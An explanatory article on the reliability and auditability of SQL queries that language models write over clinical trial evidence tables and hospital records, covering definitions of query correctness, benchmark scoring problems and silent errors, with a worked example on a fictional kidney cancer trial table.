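# Database queries written by language models in clinical evidence review: reliability and auditability

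## Evidence tables, database queries and the models that write them

Text-to-SQL is the translation of a plain-language question into an SQL query, which specifies the rows a database should select and the fields it should return. SQL stands for Structured Query Language, and most databases that store their contents in tables accept some version of it. Programmers and data analysts have written these queries themselves for decades. Large language models now write them too, and clinicians and researchers have started to use such models to search tables of clinical trials, hospital records and databases of medical literature. The database returns exactly the rows that match the model's query, so an error in the query can leave out a trial that belongs in the answer, even when the query looks sensible.

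### From trials to an evidence table

A single clinical trial seldom settles how well a treatment works, so a systematic review draws its conclusions from all the studies that meet criteria set in advance. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) describe the procedure in *Starting a review*, a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an international non-profit network that produces such reviews. The review team first publishes a protocol with its question and methods. At least two people then select the studies and extract the data independently, which makes one person's mistake less likely to affect the result. The procedure is strict because drug licensing and insurance coverage depend partly on systematic reviews, which therefore have to hold up as "auditable processes for legal examination". Any later query of a review's data should arguably meet the same standard.

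Reviews take a long time to produce. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, say the average review takes five experts and 67 weeks. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in the Cochrane handbook's *Introduction*, write that a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol. Meanwhile, new trial results keep being published. In *Updating a review*, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) cite a study of 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005. The median time before a review needed an update was 5.5 years, and 7% were already out of date when they were published. Those figures are old, and cancer immunotherapy probably moves faster than medicine as a whole did then.

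One response is the living systematic review, which Cochrane (2017) defines as one that is "continually updated, incorporating relevant new evidence as it becomes available". In practice, reviewers may search the literature every month and quickly add new evidence to the published review. This takes considerable resources, so Cumpston and Flemyng recommend it mainly for important questions where new, potentially decisive evidence often appears.

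A review, living or not, produces a table. Cochrane requires its authors to describe every included study in a table that gives the participants, treatments, comparison, outcomes and study design (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024, *Collecting data*). An evidence table is a table of this kind, with one row per trial record and one column (or field) per recorded feature. In a living review, clinicians, guideline panels and people planning new trials return to the table with questions that the original reviewers did not anticipate.

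One trial can have several trial records, because researchers often publish its results more than once, for instance with early results first and longer follow-up some years later. Li and colleagues insist that a review should count each study once, however many reports it has. Reviewers therefore link reports by registration number, author names, sponsor, number of participants and similar clues. This can be difficult, because two papers on the same trial may not cite each other or may disagree on details.

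Much of the recent work on trial questions relies on IOTOX, a living evidence table of cancer trials. The trials test immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that let the immune system's T cells attack a tumour. Roy Choudhury and colleagues at Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic used a version with 159 trial records and 32 fields. The fields include identifiers, cancer type, drug and drug class, the comparison treatment, trial phase, enrolment, endpoints and length of follow-up. One field marks a record as an original publication or a follow-up, which suggests that a single trial can have more than one row.

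The team deliberately left the table as it was, with its abbreviations, alternative disease names and variant spellings. The team's instructions to its language model list the publication field as "Originial publication or Follow-up", a misspelling the model has to reproduce because it must copy field names exactly.

### Hospital records and literature databases

Hospital records are a second, much larger kind of database that people query in this way. Researchers usually use MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from patients admitted to intensive care or the emergency department at a Boston hospital. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays. While IOTOX would fit on a large sheet of paper, MIMIC-IV is spread over many tables that a query has to link.

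Al Attrach and colleagues give an example query for finding which three drugs doctors most often prescribed to patients aged 60 or over, after a diagnosis of unspecified anaemia and during the same hospital visit. The query is more than twenty lines long and can go wrong at any step. It looks up the diagnosis code in one table, finds the patients with that code in another, takes their ages from a third and their prescriptions from a fourth, and then checks that each prescription came after the diagnosis.

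People search literature databases such as PubMed for articles with Boolean queries, which combine search terms with AND and OR. NYU's *PubMed*, a library guide, advises searchers to join synonyms with OR and separate concepts with AND, as in "(epilepsy OR seizures OR convulsions) AND (marijuana OR cannabis)". Someone then reads the results, so a few irrelevant articles do little harm. Cochrane therefore tells reviewers to maximise sensitivity, the share of relevant records that a search finds, while keeping a reasonable share of the results relevant. Language models also write Boolean queries. However, the review-methods manual of JBI, an evidence-based healthcare organisation, cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT's queries had lower sensitivity and so risked missing studies.

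Broad searches are less suitable for answering questions from a trial table. Someone who asks how many phase 3 trials tested a drug wants a number, and usually nobody reads the surrounding rows to check whether it makes sense.

### Why the questions go through an analyst

Roy Choudhury and colleagues give examples of questions people ask of an evidence table, such as which phase 3 trials tested a certain class of drug together with chemotherapy, or how many trials used a comparison treatment other than chemotherapy. Answering either question takes a database query or careful filtering of a spreadsheet, so they say most questions pass through an analyst. Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *FD-NL2SQL*, an earlier paper from largely the same team. They write that few clinicians have learned to query databases, and that going through an analyst slows down anyone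 who wants to revise a question after seeing the answer. Al Attrach and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for hospital records, with programmers often extracting the data. None of these papers backs the claim with a survey, but the length of the anaemia query is consistent with it.

The existing shortcuts also have problems. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that keyword search on a trial registry cannot reliably enforce several requirements at once, such as a biomarker, a phase and an endpoint. People can use dashboards only for questions the designers foresaw.

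Besides being able to write SQL, an analyst who has worked with a table for a while knows which spellings occur in it, which of two similar fields holds the comparison treatment and which trials appear twice. Some questions concern a derived attribute, which is a feature that the table does not store but that can be inferred from one it does, such as a drug's class from its name. Reviewers work these out themselves, question by question, and not always in the same way. A language model that takes over from the analyst needs a source for all of this knowledge as well as the ability to write SQL.

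### What an SQL query states

The table below is fictional. It has eight records of seven trials, few enough to check any query by eye.

| record | trial | cancer type | drug class | phase | enrolled | publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A | Renal cell | PD1 | 3 | 800 | original |
| R2 | A | Renal cell | PD1 | 3 | 800 | follow-up |
| R3 | B | Renal cell | PD1 | 3 | 650 | original |
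| R4 | C | RCC | PD1 | 3 | 900 | original |
| R5 | D | Renal cell | PD1 | 3 | missing | original |
| R6 | E | Renal cell | PD-L1 | 3 | 700 | original |
| R7 | F | Renal cell | PD1 | 2 | 520 | original |
| R8 | G | Melanoma | PD1 | 3 | 840 | original |

The drug classes are named after the proteins they block. Cancer World's *Immunotherapy toxicities demand a joined up approach from oncologists and organ specialists* explains that PD-1 is on T cells, while PD-L1 is on cancer cells and some others. When the two bind, the T cell stays inactive, and a drug can prevent this by blocking either protein. PD-1 inhibitors and PD-L1 inhibitors are closely related but distinct classes, so a question about one does not cover the other. A trial's phase is its stage of testing; phase 3 trials are usually large comparisons of a new treatment with the existing one.

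A simple query on this table, if the database stores it under the name "trials", looks like this:

```sql
SELECT trial, enrolled
FROM trials
WHERE phase = 2;
```

SELECT lists the fields to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE gives the test a row must pass. The test "phase = 2" is a condition, which consists of a field, a comparison and a value. The query returns one row, for trial F, with 520 people.

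AND and OR combine conditions. With AND, a row must meet both conditions, so "Renal cell" and phase 2 gives only R7. With OR, it must meet at least one, so "phase 2 or melanoma" gives R7 and R8. An ordinary equality test matches text exactly as stored, so it treats "PD1" and "PD-1" as different values, even though any oncologist would read them as the same thing.

COUNT returns a number instead of the rows. Counting the rows whose cancer type is "Renal cell" gives 6, but those rows describe only five trials, because trial A has two of them. A clinician who asks "how many trials?" almost certainly wants 5, and to get that the query must count distinct trials.

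Missing values are the least intuitive part. A database marks a missing value with NULL, as in the enrolment field of trial D. According to Stanford CS145's course page *NULL Values*, every comparison with NULL results in NULL, which amounts to "unknown". If a query tests whether trial D's enrolment is greater than 500, for example, the outcome is unknown. SQL therefore works with three outcomes (true, false and unknown), and Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* explains that WHERE keeps a row only if the outcome is true.

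As a result, a query on the fictional table for trials with more than 500 people returns seven records, and a query for trials with 500 people or fewer returns none. R5 appears in neither result, although trial D must have enrolled some number of people. To find it, a query has to test for missing values with the condition IS NULL.

AND and OR follow the same logic. An AND with one false condition is false, and an OR with one true condition is true, whatever the unknown value might be. If one condition in an AND is unknown and the rest are true, the whole test is unknown and the query drops the row.

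### From a question to a result

Most systems that use a language model in place of an analyst work in the same way. The model splits the question into conditions and writes a query from them, and the database runs the query and returns a result. The instructions for FD-SCoPE, the system that Roy Choudhury and colleagues built for IOTOX, include an example question about colorectal cancer trials that had three or more arms (groups of patients on different treatments) and used a multikinase inhibitor as the control. The model should split this question into three conditions: the cancer type equals "Colorectal", the number of arms is at least 3, and the control arm equals "Multikinase inhibitor". The system then matches each condition to a field and a value in the table, looks up similar questions that experts have approved, and writes one query that can read the table but not change it. It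 also saves these steps so that a person can review them later.

With a table this small, reviewers could instead skip the query, paste the whole table into the model's prompt and ask for the answer. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tried this on 1,500 questions about derived attributes. The model that read the whole table named exactly the right set of trial records for 46.1% of the questions, and it missed about one relevant record in ten. FD-SCoPE, which used the same underlying model but selected the records with a query, got exactly the right set for 84.3%. The comparison covers one table and one fairly small open model (Qwen3.8-27B), and the team ran each system only once. A stronger model might well read the table more accurately, but it would still leave no query for a second person to read, question and rerun.

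Models can also write the much longer queries that hospital records require, at least for benchmark questions. Al Attrach and colleagues connected two models from 2025 to a demonstration version of MIMIC-IV with 100 patients and asked each model 100 answerable questions. Evaluators from the research group judged 94 answers from Claude Sonnet 4 correct, and 93 from gpt-oss-20B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. These scores make a "correct" query seem easier to define than it is, as a small table can show.

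### A question about kidney cancer

Suppose a clinician uses the fictional table to answer the question, "Which phase 3 trials of a PD-1 inhibitor in kidney cancer enrolled more than 500 people?"

The question contains four conditions. Renal cell carcinoma is by far the most common kidney cancer in adults, and "Renal cell" is the label that most of the rows carry. The table writes the drug class as "PD1". The phase and the enrolment are plain numbers. A competent analyst in a hurry, or a language model, might well write:

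```sql
SELECT record, trial
FROM trials
WHERE "cancer type" = 'Renal cell'
  AND "drug class" = 'PD1'
  AND phase = 3
  AND enrolled > 500;
```

(Double quotes mark field names that contain a space, and single quotes mark stored text.) Each condition in the question has its counterpart in the query, and nothing extra has crept in. The query runs without an error and returns three records:

| record | trial |
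|---|---|
| R1 | A |
| R2 | A |
| R3 | B |

The answer is two trials, A and B, with A listed twice because of its follow-up publication. Several of the omissions are correct, because trial E tested a PD-L1 inhibitor, trial F was phase 2, and trial G was in melanoma.

A person who reads the table row by row reaches a different answer. Trial C was also in kidney cancer, recorded under the abbreviation RCC, and was a phase 3 trial of a PD-1 inhibitor with 900 participants. The recorded data therefore support including trials A, B and C. Trial D meets the first three conditions, but the table has no enrolment figure for it, so the reader can't tell whether it belongs in the answer. The clinician sees only the three returned records, which include neither trial D nor trial C, the largest trial in the table.

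## What it means for a generated query to be correct

The kidney cancer query ran without an error but missed trial C. Whether to call it correct depends on the test. Researchers use the word in at least five ways, and may mean that a query:

- runs without an error;
- resembles the reference query, which is the query that a benchmark's makers treat as the right answer;
- returns the same result as the reference query on the test database (exact match);
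- would return the same result as the reference query on any database (equivalence);
- answers the question the person meant to ask.

Clinicians need an answer to the question they meant. Most published accuracy figures report exact match.

### Running and resembling

A database rejects a query that breaks the rules of SQL or names a field that does not exist, but it runs almost everything else. Databases rarely reject queries written by current models. When Roy Choudhury and colleagues compared eight systems on the IOTOX cancer trial table, at least 99% of each system's queries ran. One system's queries all ran, but only 29.2% of them returned the reference result.

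Resemblance is a stricter test, but it isn't always more useful. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues score it by comparing the two queries part by part. The fields to return (SELECT) make up 50% of the score, the conditions (WHERE) 40% and the table name (FROM) 10%.

Suppose the kidney cancer query is the reference, and a model writes the same query without the phase condition. The SELECT and FROM parts are identical, so they contribute the full 0.6. The WHERE parts share three conditions, out of four in the reference and three in the model's query, which gives an overlap of 6/7. (This counts whole conditions, while the team counted smaller pieces.) The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 6/7, or about 0.94. The model's query gets this near-perfect score even though it no longer excludes phase 2 trials.

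Two queries can also be worded differently and always return the same results. For example, one query can test whether the cancer type is "Renal cell" OR "RCC", and another can use SQL's IN to test whether it appears in a list of those two values.

On IOTOX, a query's similarity to the reference query was a poor guide to whether it returned the reference result. Roy Choudhury and colleagues found that with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it writes the query, the queries were on average 86.6% similar to the reference queries but returned the reference result for only 20.5% of questions. With zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets the question and a description of the table but no worked examples, similarity was 55.3%, but the queries returned the reference result for 49.9% of questions.

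### The same result here, or on any database

To measure execution accuracy, researchers run the generated query and a reference query on the test database and compare the results. Most benchmarks use this method because it accepts any wording that works. However, an incorrect query can return the same result as the reference query by chance.

Suppose a model answers the kidney cancer question with a query for trials that enrolled more than 600 people instead of more than 500. The result on the fictional table does not change, because the matching trials enrolled 800 and 650 people, so the query would pass an exact-match test. In a living review, reviewers might later add a trial with 550 participants, and the same query would miss it.

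Requiring two queries to be equivalent rules out results that match by chance, but no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches only small databases, with at most five rows per table, for one on which the two queries return different results. It translates both queries, and the requirement that their results differ, into logical constraints, then uses a solver to find values that satisfy them all. For the thresholds of 500 and 600, a single row with 550 participants would be enough. The program then runs both queries on the database it has found to confirm the difference.

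The team applied this stricter test to ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD, a widely used general benchmark with databases from fields such as education, sport and healthcare. The systems scored between 63.4% and 71.3% under the usual exact-match test. Each lost between 9.8 and 13.5 percentage points under the stricter one, and the top-scoring system fell to third place. The true loss may be larger, because the program counts a query as correct when the search runs out of time or the query uses an unsupported part of SQL.

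A generated query can be equivalent to the reference query and still not return what the person asked for. If the reference query for the kidney cancer question tested only for "Renal cell", the obvious query would pass every comparison with it but miss trial C.

Sometimes a question can be read in two ways. One BIRD question asks how many male patients with a diagnosis of Behçet's disease and tests between 1995 and 1997 did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations, while a generated query counts distinct patients. Both return 2 on the test database, but they would differ if one patient had two examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings defensible, because a hospital might want to know its workload or its number of patients. Comparing a generated query with a single reference doesn't show which number the person wanted.

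### Scoring the kidney cancer query

Exact match gives a query either full marks or none. Two measures that are familiar from medical testing give partial credit:

- sensitivity = relevant trials returned ÷ all relevant trials
- positive predictive value = relevant trials returned ÷ all trials returned

According to the recorded data, trials A, B and C are relevant. The obvious query returns only A and B. Its positive predictive value is 1 because both trials are relevant, and its sensitivity is 2/3 because it misses C.

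The sensitivity of 2/3 depends on leaving out trial D, whose enrolment figure is missing, and on counting trials rather than records. If that figure were above 500, there would be four relevant trials and sensitivity would fall to 1/2. If the scorer counted records instead, the query would have found three of four (R1, R2 and R3, but not R4), and sensitivity would be 3/4.

Now drop the phase condition:

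```sql
SELECT record, trial
FROM trials
WHERE "cancer type" = 'Renal cell'
  AND "drug class" = 'PD1'
  AND enrolled > 500;
```

This query adds trial F, which was phase 2, and still misses trial C.

| query | trials returned | number of trials | sensitivity | positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obvious query | A, B | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| without the phase condition | A, B, F | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
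| obvious query that also accepts "RCC" | A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The query without the phase condition returns the right number of trials, three, because its two errors cancel out. Someone who asked only for the count would get the right answer from the wrong set of trials, and a benchmark that compared only counts would mark the query correct. The obvious query would give the wrong count even though it has only one error.

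Papers often combine the two measures into F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. F1 is 0.8 for the obvious query and about 0.67 for the query without the phase condition. Both queries would score zero on exact match.

### Exact match on the oncology table

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues published one of the first tests of this kind on IOTOX in April 2026, for their system FD-NL2SQL. An oncology scientist at the Mayo Clinic wrote 500 questions, each with a reference query. The team then made 1,000 variants, each with one automatic edit to the reference query. Of the edits, 513 changed only which fields the query returned, 413 removed one or more conditions, and 74 changed a value or a threshold. A language model, Gemma 3, phrased the matching questions, and the team checked them.

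FD-NL2SQL turns a question into a query in much the same steps as its successor, FD-SCoPE. The team compared it with prompting alone, using zero-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot prompts (few-shot prompts include a few worked examples). They used four general models and SQL-R1, a model trained specifically to write SQL. The table gives exact-match percentages on all 1,500 questions.

| model | zero-shot | few-shot | chain-of-thought | FD-NL2SQL |
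|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B) | 26.9 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 29.5 | 30.9 | 13.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.6 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.3 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 39.2 |
| SQL-R1 (14B) | 3.3 | not tested | 2.9 | not tested |

FD-NL2SQL helped Qwen3 and GPT-5-nano a great deal. For GPT-5-mini, the strongest model when prompted alone, it added less than one point (about 13 questions out of 1,500), which is too little to show that the extra steps helped. SQL-R1 did very badly despite its training, which the team attributes to the unfamiliar fields and naming conventions of an oncology table.

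The best score, 40.9%, is low for questions about a single small table, but the models tested were small or mid-sized, and GPT-5-mini dates from 2025. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that single edits to expert questions may not capture the variety of questions clinicians ask.

The team kept a variant only if its query returned at least one row. In a separate test on 390 clinician-written questions for which the right answer is an empty result, zero-shot prompting scored about 95% and FD-NL2SQL about 96%. An empty result is easy to produce by mistake, so these scores are not clear evidence of an improvement on 40.9%. A query that misspells a drug class or searches the wrong field will usually return nothing, and on these questions that counts as correct.

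### How one system scored 100% and 58.9%

FD-SCoPE correctly answered all 140 questions in one set but got an exact match on 58.9% of those in another. Both sets concern fields that IOTOX records directly, and the system used the same model for both.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues generated the 140 tasks from templates. Forty require a fact about a named trial, and forty require a count of publications. The rest require either an overview of the trials in one cancer type or a list of trials that meet a few conditions. The score for a list depended only on whether the set of trial records was right. The team had used other tasks from the same templates while building the system.

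These tasks were easy for every system. Zero-shot prompting got 134 of the 140 right, and the worst of the seven alternatives got 127. Most errors came from a trial or drug name that differed from the stored form, or from a condition on the wrong field. FD-SCoPE's perfect score shows that it handles names well, but is weak evidence of how it would perform on harder questions.

The expected answer to each of the 1,500 benchmark questions is a particular set of trials with particular fields. A query may return extra fields, but if it omits one that the reference query returns, the whole answer counts as wrong. This matters most when the question does not specify the fields. Someone who asks for bladder cancer trials of a certain drug class has not said whether to include the author, the year or the trial phase, but the reference query includes some of these.

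Roy Choudhury and colleagues also scored the same answers by trial records alone, which lets readers separate the two kinds of failure. The closest competitor was their version of DAIL-SQL, a published method that gives the model eight worked examples chosen for similarity to the question. All figures are percentages.

| system | exact match | sensitivity | positive predictive value | exactly the right trial records |
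|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-SCoPE | 58.9 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 63.3 |
| DAIL-SQL style | 55.2 | 68.6 | 74.7 | 64.6 |
| Zero-shot | 49.9 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 57.3 |
| Few-shot | 49.3 | 65.2 | 71.5 | 59.9 |
| Chain-of-thought | 20.5 | 68.4 | 72.4 | 60.5 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the generated queries retrieved exactly the right records for 60.5% of the questions but matched the reference result for only 20.5%. For roughly two questions in five, the queries seem to have selected the right trials but returned the wrong fields. Many of those answers would still have been useful to a clinician who wanted to know which trials exist.

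The choice of output fields also explains FD-SCoPE's lead on exact match. It beat the DAIL-SQL style system by 3.7 points on that measure (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.5), but returned exactly the right records slightly less often (63.3% against 64.6%), so the two systems look about equal at finding the trials. FD-SCoPE adds likely context fields to its output, and when the team switched off this feature on a 300-question subset, exact match fell by 7 points. The lead on exact match should be treated with some caution, because the team had access to these questions while developing FD-SCoPE and did not tune the competing methods in the same way.

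The systems in the table use different methods, but all of them found exactly the right records for between 57% and 65% of questions. They use the same model, so they may share its weaknesses. The benchmark may also be limiting their scores, since FD-SCoPE reached 84.3% on derived attributes, which one would expect to be harder.

One possible cause is that Gemma 3 was given the original question as well as the edited query when it phrased each new question. If the edit had removed a condition, the new wording might still have mentioned it, and a system that followed the wording would then have returned too few trials. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that any such mismatch lowers the maximum score every system can reach, but they do not estimate how many questions have one.

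### When the reference query is wrong

Other benchmarks have this problem on a large scale. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and found errors in 263 (52.8%). They also examined the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark, that have public reference queries, and found errors in 76 (62.8%).

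An AI agent first tested each reference query by running further queries on the database. Two researchers then independently judged every example the agent flagged, and the team searched for similar errors elsewhere in the same databases. For BIRD, the team also added errors from an earlier audit. They sorted the errors into four types, and a question can have more than one type.

| type of error | example from BIRD | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
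|---|---|---|---|
| the query does not match the question | the question excludes the boundary values of a range, and the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| the query misreads the database | a query about schools lacks the condition that separates schools from school districts | 152 | 44 |
| the subject knowledge is wrong | the annotator takes "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
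| the question is ambiguous | a "doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Misreading the database is the most common type of mistake. A reference query that overlooked "RCC" in the fictional table would be an example, because only someone who looked at the stored values would notice the error.

Errors in subject knowledge are rarer, but they can directly affect medical questions. Several BIRD questions calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. In January 2026, that method would give an age of 60 for someone born in December 1966, who was still 59. A search for patients aged 60 or over would therefore include this person, and a model that calculated the age correctly could be marked wrong.

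The definition of an error is broad enough to include unclear instructions about output format, and not every error changes the result. To see how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. In six cases they also had to change the data, because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result by chance. They then ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions.

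Twelve of the 16 systems scored higher after the corrections. Systems moved an average of five places in the ranking, and up to nine places in either direction. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh.

With only 100 questions, systems a point or two apart can easily swap places by chance, but CHESS's 19-point rise is much too large to explain that way. Jin and colleagues looked at 12 questions where CHESS gained a point after they corrected only the reference query. In five of them, the annotator had forgotten to count distinct items, which is the same mistake as counting trial A twice.

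Klopfenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They inspected 50 cases in which a query from the leading system passed BIRD's usual test but failed their stricter one. The generated query was at fault in only 26% of these cases, and the reference query was at fault in more than half. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the usual test but failed the stricter one. Of these questions, 31 had a faulty reference query, three were ambiguous, and only two involved real mistakes by the systems.

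An exact-match score of 58.9% does not measure how many answers would mislead a clinician. Some of the 41.1% that failed were missing fields, and some probably failed because of faults in the benchmark. Some of the answers that passed may still be misleading, since a query can match a faulty reference or match a good one by luck.

### Scientific questions and hospital records

Medical and scientific questions often rely on unstated rules. *BiomedSQL* (Koretsky, Willey and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around such rules, with 68,000 questions about genes, diseases and drugs. For example, a user might ask which genetic variants are "significantly associated" with Alzheimer's disease. In genome-wide studies, researchers usually take this to mean a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, but that threshold isn't in the question or the field names.

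The best automated system matched the reference result on 62.6% of the questions. Two expert analysts scored 90% on a sample of them. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so the gap has probably narrowed since. The questions come from only 40 templates, which makes the benchmark less varied than its size suggests.

Koretsky and colleagues point out that a biomedical question often has several valid queries, so they also had a language model judge the final written answers. For one version of their system, the judge marked 84.6% of answers correct, although only 55.9% of query results matched the reference. Many of the mismatches may not have made the answers wrong, or the judge may have been lenient.

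*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also avoids relying on a single reference result, but does so with checklists. Its benchmark has 633 tasks on the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. Each task has an expert checklist for the query and another for its result, and a language model marks both. A query can pass with unusual wording, but if it fails an essential item, such as selecting the right group of patients, it gets no credit for that part of the checklist.

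The best of 22 models, GPT-5-mini, scored 74.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5% on easy tasks and 67.2% on hard ones. Many failures came from defining the patient group too loosely, for instance by using diagnosis codes that were too broad.

Scores on hospital data depend heavily on the benchmark. In *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records* (2026), a very small model reached 94.3% on the benchmark MIMICSQL after training on thousands of examples. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) tests one system with two models, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They scored 34.4% and 35.0% on EHRSQL, a public benchmark with a fixed reference query for each question, but 55.2% and 5.6% on questions from a real clinical setting. The EHRSQL scores alone would have given no reason to prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

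### What newer models can do

The most informative recent test, *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026), comes from the drug company Bayer. Each question contains a known trap for epidemiologists. One asks for the one-year incidence of gout, which includes only new cases. An incorrect query counts everyone with a gout diagnosis in that year, including people who have had gout for a decade. Another asks for patients with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL in a database that records glucose in mixed units. A query passes if its logic avoids the trap, whatever its wording.

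The team put about 150 such questions to each of two versions of a patient database, one in its original format and one in a standard research format. A fixed procedure that wrote a query, ran it and reported the result, with no chance to revise, avoided the trap about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the queries for the standard format, so the lack of a capable model does not explain this result.

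Systems that could inspect the data, run trial queries and revise their work did much better. The best of them, using Claude Sonnet 5, scored 83% on the original format and 84% on the standard one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 75% on both. The older and smaller gpt-oss-120b improved little or not at all with these abilities.

Sonnet 5's accuracy stayed about the same when it lost its specialised query-writing tools and had to write the SQL itself. It still had tools for inspecting the tables and looking up medical codes, which suggests that looking at the data matters as much as writing good SQL.

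The scores are an upper limit, because each question tests for a single trap and a query that avoids it may be wrong in some other way. Two language models graded the answers. They agreed on 82% of them for the original format and 87% for the standard one, and a third model decided the rest.

Ziletti and colleagues report more than 95% agreement with reference queries on routine descriptive questions, based on earlier work by two members of the team. So the 40.9% and 58.9% on IOTOX don't show the limit of what current models can do with a simple table. The remaining difficulty is more in knowing what the person meant and what the data contain. Between July and September 2026, 36 people used the Bayer system for real projects. The serious mistakes the team saw came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible numbers, such as a count of billing records when the user wanted a count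 of hospital stays.

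## Queries that run but return the wrong trials

A silent error is a wrong answer from a query that runs normally and gives no warning. When the kidney cancer query returns only trials A and B, the error is silent because nothing on the screen suggests that trial C exists.

*TAHOE* (2026), a paper on how text-to-SQL systems can learn from their errors, sorts errors by how they can be detected. If a query breaks the rules of SQL, the database rejects it with a message that the model can use to try again. A wrong filter doesn't stop a query from running, so detecting it takes a known right answer or a person who checks the result. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* that "nothing in the result of a wrong query marks it as wrong".

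Better systems make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes seem to be queries that run but return the wrong results. *Reward Blindness* (2026) gives figures for four systems, all using the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set.

| system | wrong queries | wrong in meaning, not in SQL syntax | share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL (splits the task into steps) | 989 | 835 | 84% |
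| Zero-shot prompting | 684 | 589 | 86% |
| MAC-SQL (divides the task among several agents) | 631 | 601 | 95% |
| CHESS | 497 | 490 | 99% |

Some of these queries may be correct, because many of BIRD's reference queries are faulty. But the same pattern appears in *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), which tests a newer system for financial data. All 117 of the system's wrong answers came from queries that ran.

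### Seven errors on the fictional table

The obvious kidney cancer query already contains three silent errors. Four more come from changing one thing in it.

| error | what the query does | records returned | effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| value stored under another name | accepts "Renal cell" but not "RCC" | R1, R2, R3 | misses trial C |
| missing value | compares trial D's blank enrolment with 500 | R1, R2, R3 | leaves out trial D, which may belong |
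| publications counted as trials | counts rows | R1, R2, R3 | gives three trials instead of two |
| dropped condition | no longer tests the drug class | R1, R2, R3, R6 | adds trial E |
| added condition | also requires a follow-up publication | R2 | loses trial B |
| wrong field | looks for "PD1" under cancer type | none | loses A and B |
| spelling that matches nothing | looks for "PD-1" instead of "PD1" | none | loses A and B |

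A dropped condition makes the answer too broad. Without the drug class, the query also returns a trial of a PD-L1 inhibitor. Without the cancer type, it adds R8, the melanoma trial, but it also adds R4, which is trial C, and this partly corrects another mistake. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that zero-shot prompting on IOTOX often dropped conditions when a question had several.

An added condition makes the answer too narrow. It might be left over from an earlier question in the same chat or come from a stored example the model is using as a guide. Under FD-SCoPE's instructions, the model must never copy values from unrelated examples or add extra filters.

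In the fictional table, a query that searches the wrong field returns nothing, because the cancer type and drug class fields share no values. Confusing fields with similar contents is riskier. IOTOX has separate fields for the treatment and the control arm, and the same drug can appear in either. A query that searched for a control drug in the treatment field could return a normal-looking list of the wrong trials.

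A misspelled value usually gives an empty result, which at least looks odd. If the clinician asked for a count, however, the answer would be 0, and that could pass for a finding that no such trials exist. The misspelling is also harder to notice when the query accepts several values. Suppose the clinician asks about PD-1 and PD-L1 inhibitors together:

```sql
SELECT record, trial
FROM trials
WHERE "cancer type" = 'Renal cell'
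  AND "drug class" IN ('PD-1', 'PD-L1')
  AND phase = 3
  AND enrolled > 500;
```

This query returns only R6. In the table, "PD-L1" is written with a hyphen and "PD1" without one, so the half of the condition meant to find PD-1 inhibitors matches nothing. The clinician sees one trial of a PD-L1 inhibitor and might conclude that nobody has run a large trial of a PD-1 inhibitor in kidney cancer.

When a query returns nothing, the MAC-SQL-style system that Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested on IOTOX revises it up to three times, while FD-SCoPE leaves the empty result as it is. Revising can correct a misspelling, but it can also loosen a condition that the clinician needed, which would replace a correct empty answer with a list of trials that don't meet that condition.

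Counting publications as trials could cause large errors on the real table. *SCOPE* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that IOTOX has 159 records but only 105 different trial registration numbers. If each number identifies one trial, a query that counted rows would overstate the number of trials by about 50%.

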